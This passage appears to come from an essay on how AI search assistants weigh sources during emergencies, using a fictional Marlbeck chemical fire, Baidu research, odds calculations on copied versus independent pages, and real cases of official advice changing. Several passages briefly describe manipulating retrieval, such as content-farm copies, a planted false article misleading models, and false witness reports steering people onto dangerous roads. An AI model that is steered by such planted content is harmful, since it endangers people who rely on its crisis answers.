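1. The source must suit the question. Government and company websites pass automatically. An individual passes only if their field fully matches the subject and their record looks reliable, judging by such things as credentials, publishing history and audience. If the question explicitly calls for an official source, only official sources qualify.
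2. The information must still apply. The system estimates the date that the content describes, which may be much earlier than the publication date, and compares it with an estimated expiry date for that question.
3. Outside evidence must support the page's factual claims. One relevant claim that the system can't confirm is enough to reject the page.

Replacing the fixed grades with the first test raised the share of answers that passed an automated quality check by 5.2 percentage points. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new answer more often than the old one, by 2.7 percentage points. Baidu ran these tests on its own product, and the queries were not specific to emergencies.

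In Marlbeck, the warehouse company would automatically pass the source test, although it may have reason to play down what it was storing. A resident with eighty followers would probably fail it, despite having a clear view of the smoke. The fire department's 3:10 notice would pass the source test but could fail the third test because nobody else would have confirmed its claims yet. A system that rejects unconfirmed pages can therefore reject the best source because it published first.

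As Baidu's researchers say, how much weight a source deserves depends on the question. Their test mostly checks whether a source knows the subject, but in a crisis an assistant also needs to know the source's role in the matter.

### Three kinds of crisis question

An evacuation order is in force once the agency with the power to issue it does so, and it remains in force until that agency lifts it, even if a scientist shows that it is unwise. To determine whether an order is in force, an assistant only has to establish that the notice is genuine and current, and that it comes from the agency in charge of that place.

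Whether the tap water is safe is a different sort of question, because a utility can't make water safe by declaring it so. The utility is usually the best single source because it has the samples and the chemists, but other evidence can outweigh its word. In Flint, Michigan, in 2015, state officials wrongly maintained that the water was safe while outside researchers and a local pediatrician were finding evidence of lead contamination. Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 shows that the two questions can have different answers, since the state really had issued an alert but no missile was coming.

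When a building is struck in a war, a government that comments on who did it may be responsible itself. Its denial is then weak evidence, because it would probably deny the strike either way. An admission is much stronger evidence, because few governments falsely admit to hitting a building such as a hospital.

One way to measure the weight of a statement is to ask how much more likely the source would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. The numbers here are invented:

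| Official statement | Chance of the statement if it is true | Chance of the statement if it is false | How strongly it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The evacuation order is in force" | 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 |
| "The water is safe to drink" | 95% | 10% | 9.5 to 1 |
| "We did not strike the building" | 99% | 95% | 1.04 to 1 |
| "We struck the building" | 5% | 1% | 5 to 1 |

The ministry's denial is almost worthless but its admission is useful, so an assistant that gave the ministry a single reliability score would misjudge at least one of them.

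A single body can also play all three roles in one event. Marlbeck's fire department issues the evacuation order, is an expert witness on the smoke, and is an interested party on whether it should have noticed that the warehouse's chemical inventory was out of date. If a resident asks about all three in one message, the assistant should state the order as fact, attribute the smoke assessment to the department, and look for another source on whether the department was at fault.

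### Twenty pages against one bulletin

Suppose an assistant finds twenty web pages reporting that a warning has been cancelled and one official bulletin stating that it is in force. Each page is right 70% of the time and the bulletin 99% of the time. Before reading any of them, the assistant considers it equally likely that the warning is in force or cancelled.

If the twenty pages are independent, meaning that each publisher found out for itself, every page multiplies the odds of "cancelled" by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. The bulletin divides them by 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99:

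odds of "cancelled" = 2.33²⁰ ÷ 99 ≈ 230,000 to 1

(The calculation uses the exact value of 0.7 ÷ 0.3.) If all twenty pages copy one text, they amount to a single witness who is right 70% of the time:

odds of "in force" = 99 ÷ 2.33 ≈ 42 to 1

The same twenty-one documents therefore support opposite answers, depending entirely on where the pages got their information. Under these assumptions, six independent pages are just enough to outweigh the bulletin, by about 1.6 to 1.

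The pages' unanimity also suggests that they are copies, because copies nearly always agree, while independent pages that are each right 70% of the time seldom would. Even if the agency had cancelled the warning, about six of twenty such independent pages should have got it wrong, and all twenty would agree only about 0.08% of the time. Suppose the assistant begins 99% sure that the pages are independent and allows a 1% chance that they all copy one text. Once it takes the unanimity into account, the odds still favor "in force" by about 38 to 1. The odds would favor "cancelled" only if the assistant began more than 36,000 to 1 sure that the pages are independent.

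This version of the calculation allows for only two possibilities, that the sources are all independent or all copied, and real cases fall in between. Twenty news sites may also agree because they have all read a genuine cancellation from the agency. In that case, the assistant should be able to find the cancellation on the agency's own page or alert feed. If it can't, it should fetch the official page again before believing any of the twenty.

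When synthetic content is mass-produced, an assistant should mainly ask whether its sources are independent, because the number of pages making a claim no longer indicates how many people checked it. One operator can publish twenty pages making the same claim for almost nothing. A language model can also reword a text so thoroughly that no two versions share a sentence, so a filter that looks for matching wording will treat them as separate reports.

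An assistant therefore has to count origins instead of pages. Zhong and colleagues describe a step that merges passages with the same meaning but keeps them apart when they come from different origins or add evidence. To trace an origin, the assistant could look for:

- a statement of how the publisher knows, such as a call to the fire chief at 2:40
- a shared mistake, such as the same misspelled street, which suggests a common source
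- details that only someone on the scene would have
- a common owner behind several sites

An assistant should count pages as one source unless there is some sign that they have separate origins. A drawback of this rule is that it gives somewhat less weight to a small local outlet that did its own reporting but didn't explain how. The outlet can avoid this by adding one sentence about its source, while a content farm would have to make up a source.

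A phone alert, a web page and a post on X also count as one source if they all come from the same county. Their agreement is good evidence that the message is genuine, which is enough to establish that an order is in force, but it is not further evidence that the county has assessed the smoke correctly.

### The time and place a notice covers

The 99% in the example assumes that the bulletin is current. If there is a 10% chance that the agency has changed the warning since issuing it, the bulletin's reliability falls to about 89%, and its weight falls from 99:1 to about 8:1. Against twenty copies of one text, the odds that the warning is in force drop from 42:1 to 3.5:1. Official notices become less reliable quickly as they age, but the assistant can check for a newer one in a second or two.

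An assistant that prefers recently published pages can pick outdated information. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, someone searched on August 30, 2026, for the spokesperson of the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee. A page published two weeks earlier named the skier Eileen Gu, but it described a 2021 deal. The right answer, the actress Liu Yifei, was in an August 2024 announcement. Likewise, a rewrite of Marlbeck's 3:10 notice that appeared after the 4:00 extension would be the newest page, but its information would be out of date.

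Teaching Baidu's system to date a page's content instead of the page itself raised the share of answers that passed the automated check by 4.1 percentage points. However, the system dates content only to the day, and a crisis query may need the time to the minute. It also stores expiry dates for known queries, but it can't have one for a fire that started twenty minutes ago. The Common Alerting Protocol is a better basis for judging whether emergency information is current. An assistant that reads the agency's feed can follow updates and cancellations to the latest message, and it should include that message's time in its answer.

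Place is just as important, because one emergency can produce several correct notices with different advice, as the Pacific tsunami did in 2025. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should generally make a reasonable guess and state it. In one example, a user asks about colleges in Rochester. The better response assumes Rochester, New York, and invites a correction, and asking which Rochester the user means is considered a mistake. During a flood, the same approach could give someone in Minnesota the evacuation order for a city in another state. The Spec makes an exception when a wrong assumption would be too harmful, which is clearly the case for evacuation advice. If the user hasn't given a location, the assistant should ask for it and show the instructions for each zone in the meantime.

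### The cost of each mistake

Even an answer that is probably right may be too risky to give. The assistant should report a cancellation only if:

odds of "cancelled" > cost of a false "cancelled" ÷ cost of a false "in force"

Suppose that wrongly sending people back to a flooding beach is 500 times as bad as wrongly keeping them away for another hour. The assistant should then report that the warning is cancelled only if the odds of that exceed 500 to 1. In the earlier example, six independent pages made "cancelled" the likelier answer, but it would take thirteen to justify reporting it. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but for a tsunami, any plausible ratio means the assistant should wait for the agency's own cancellation.

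The assistant should not always choose the more alarming answer. Under Marlbeck's 3:10 notice, people south of the canal should stay indoors, so advising them to leave "to be safe" would send them into the smoke. Advice to boil water is good for bacteria but harmful when the problem is nitrate, because boiling concentrates it. People would also soon ignore an assistant that often raised false alarms, as the one in Fadurudeen's test did without its full instructions.

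The safest default is usually the latest official instruction for the user's location, whether it is to leave or to stay. The agency that issued it has already weighed the dangers of both, using information about wind, roads and shelters that the assistant probably lacks.

### When to show the notice itself

A summary can leave out the condition that makes an instruction safe. When someone asks whether to leave, shelter or drink the water, the assistant should therefore quote the issuing agency first and include its name, the time, the area and a link. It can then explain terms such as "shelter in place" below the quote. Many official notices are short enough to quote in full, so this adds little reading.

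The assistant should decline to summarize when it would have to guess. This happens when the notice gives different instructions for different zones and the user's location is unknown, when two official notices conflict, and when the assistant can't confirm that the notice is current. It should still give a useful reply. In Marlbeck, a good answer would be: "I found no official notice about this fire as of 2:30 p.m. Two websites name the chemical as chlorine, but neither gives a source. The fire department is responsible for evacuation orders." The assistant should then link to the department's page and give the emergency number.

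People may ask an assistant because they find official notices hard to read. If a notice is full of jargon or in a language the user doesn't read, quoting it is not enough. The assistant should translate or rephrase it, keep every place name and condition, and show the original beside its version so that a neighbor or relative can check it.

### Official advice that turns out to be wrong

An assistant that always lets the official source settle the answer can repeat mistaken advice. In February 2020, it would have told Americans that masks did not protect them from COVID-19, and it would have continued to do so until the CDC changed its recommendation in April.

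Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody could have known in February which critics would turn out to be right. The feeds that carried good arguments for masks also carried the theory that 5G networks caused the disease. An assistant that dropped official advice whenever it found a confident critic would have given worse advice overall.

That reply is good, but it only shows that the assistant shouldn't have sided with the critics. The assistant could still have separated what the health authorities advised from whether masks worked. The authorities decided what to advise, so the assistant could have reported their advice as fact, with a date. Whether masks worked was a question for expert evidence, which was limited and disputed. In his message, the Surgeon General also urged people to leave masks for health workers, who needed them for protection, so part of the advice was about scarce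 supplies. The assistant could have pointed this out and noted that a homemade covering cost little and took nothing from hospitals.

A harder case arose on November 19, 2025, when the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The agency now called that statement "not an evidence-based claim," arguing that studies had not ruled out a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism," stayed on the page with an asterisk, and a note said the agency had kept it under an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. An assistant that quoted the heading would have contradicted one that summarized the text, though both cited the same official page.

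Tests based on site type would not have caught the problem. Baidu's system passes government pages automatically at its first step, though its check of individual claims might have rejected this one.

An assistant can handle this case without guessing at anyone's motives. Whether vaccines cause autism is a question for expert evidence, so the CDC is one source among many. The research findings had not reversed. For instance, a Danish study of more than 650,000 children had found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Health authorities in other countries answer to different governments, so they are more independent of a decision in Washington than another US federal page would be. The assistant should give the answer that the research supports and report that the CDC changed its wording and when, because a parent deciding about a vaccination during a measles outbreak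 needs both.

A serious objection is that letting an assistant discount official advice gives AI companies the power to overrule a public health agency, and that they may use it more readily against governments they dislike. No rule removes that danger completely. Checking whether the evidence changed along with the advice is better than judging whether the officials seem political, because outsiders can verify the result and the test works the same way under any administration. The CDC's change on masks would have passed, since it followed growing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus.

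An assistant that doubts one of an agency's statements should not therefore doubt everything the agency publishes. The CDC page on autism was no reason to distrust the agency's list of clinics offering measles shots. An assistant that stopped using the CDC would lose a good source on many practical questions.

### Silent agencies and local witnesses

In Marlbeck's first hour, an assistant has no official source to rank first. It might wait for one because a wrong instruction can kill, as the two websites that recommended the river bridge show. But people near the warehouse have to do something at 2:30, and if the assistant offers nothing, they are left with those websites.

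Emergency agencies publish general advice for chemical smoke in advance, such as going indoors, closing the windows and turning off ventilation. An assistant can give this advice, label it as general, and tell the user to follow any order from the fire department as soon as one appears. The advice may not be ideal for this particular fire, but a person who goes indoors can still leave later and avoids the risk of driving into the smoke and being unable to turn around.

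The assistant must not present an agency's silence as reassurance, but it should tell the user how long the silence has lasted. After an hour, for example, it could say "the department has not posted since 3:10" so the user knows the notice may be out of date. When a government deliberately withholds information, as during Venezuela's earthquakes, an official-first rule would let the censor decide what people learn. In that case, the rule should cover only which orders are in force, and the assistant should give more weight to independent reporters and aid organizations on everything else.

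Residents often know things before any agency does. A resident standing by the river at 2:25 can see whether smoke is crossing the bridge, while the fire crew is on the other side of the building. On that question, the resident is a better source than the fire department. Zhong and colleagues recognize that first-hand access can make a source suitable, but a test based on credentials and audience would still screen out most witnesses.

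Anyone can now generate a convincing witness, complete with video, but counting independent origins still helps. Starting from even odds, if each witness is right 70% of the time, three independent reports of smoke on a bridge raise the odds of smoke to about 13 to 1, while three copies of one post raise them only to 2.3 to 1. The assistant should decide how to use such reports based on the harm an error would do. Avoiding the bridge does little harm if there is another safe road, so even weak evidence justifies a warning. Telling people that the bridge is clear needs much stronger evidence, preferably from the fire department or the police. Because an attacker could use false reports of smoke to push people onto a worse road, the assistant should name an alternative route only if it has good evidence that the route is safe.

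### Fixed lists and case-by-case judgment

A company can build these distinctions into an assistant through a fixed list of trusted sites, the model's own judgment, or both.

Besides being hard to flood with synthetic content, a fixed list of sources is predictable, and outsiders can read it, test it and complain about it. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction for medicine. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes healthcare versions of OpenAI's models, released to developers on November 24, that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. A curated index suits medical research well because the research accumulates over years. But an evacuation order may last only forty minutes, so a list of sites helps only if the assistant also reads the current notices on them.

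Lists can also miss small local outlets, even the list of about 8,000 rated websites that Vykopal and colleagues used. A single grade per site can't show that a ministry is a decisive source on its own orders but a nearly worthless one when it denies a strike. And a listed site can change overnight, as the CDC's page did.

Case-by-case judgment can handle all of that in principle, but the model doing the judging can be fooled. In laboratory tests, one false article at the top of the results misled strong models, and repetition could reverse a model's preference for credible sources. A model's judgment can also vary from one user to the next, as Grok's replies about the airport video did.

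The wording of the question seems to be a smaller problem. When Vykopal and colleagues worded claims as a believer would, rather than as a fact-checker would, GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, but the margins of error overlapped. Perplexity's share barely changed. These results are reassuring about which sources assistants choose, but an assistant can cite good pages and still slant its answer toward what the user seems to believe.

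To check whether an order is in force, an assistant should use a list of sources, because the law or the government has already decided who may issue the order. The list should record what each source has the authority to do, not how trustworthy it is in general. An entry might read "Marlbeck fire department: evacuation orders for fires within the town," with the address of its alert feed and a backup, such as the county, in case the department issues nothing. For questions about water, smoke or vaccines, the assistant should weigh the evidence and give significant weight to what health agencies say. Questions about who is to blame also require judgment, starting with identifying who has a stake in the answer.

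Zhong and colleagues' results modestly support this division. Answers improved when sources were judged by how well they fit the question rather than by fixed grades, and the system still used only official sources for questions that require them.

The assistant still has to decide which kind of question a person is asking, and people under stress often mix them. "Is it safe to go home?" could mean "Has the county lifted the order?" or "Is the air clean?" The assistant should answer the first question from the agency's feed and the second from the available measurements, and say so if the order has ended but nobody has tested the air.

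Occupied territory is the hardest case for a list of who has the power to issue orders, because two governments may each claim that right over the same town. A resident may need to know both governments' orders, because one government's forces control the roads and the other knows where it is about to strike. The assistant should show each order under the name of the authority that issued it. It doesn't need to settle whose claim is lawful first, because a resident can decide whether to take a particular road tonight without knowing that.
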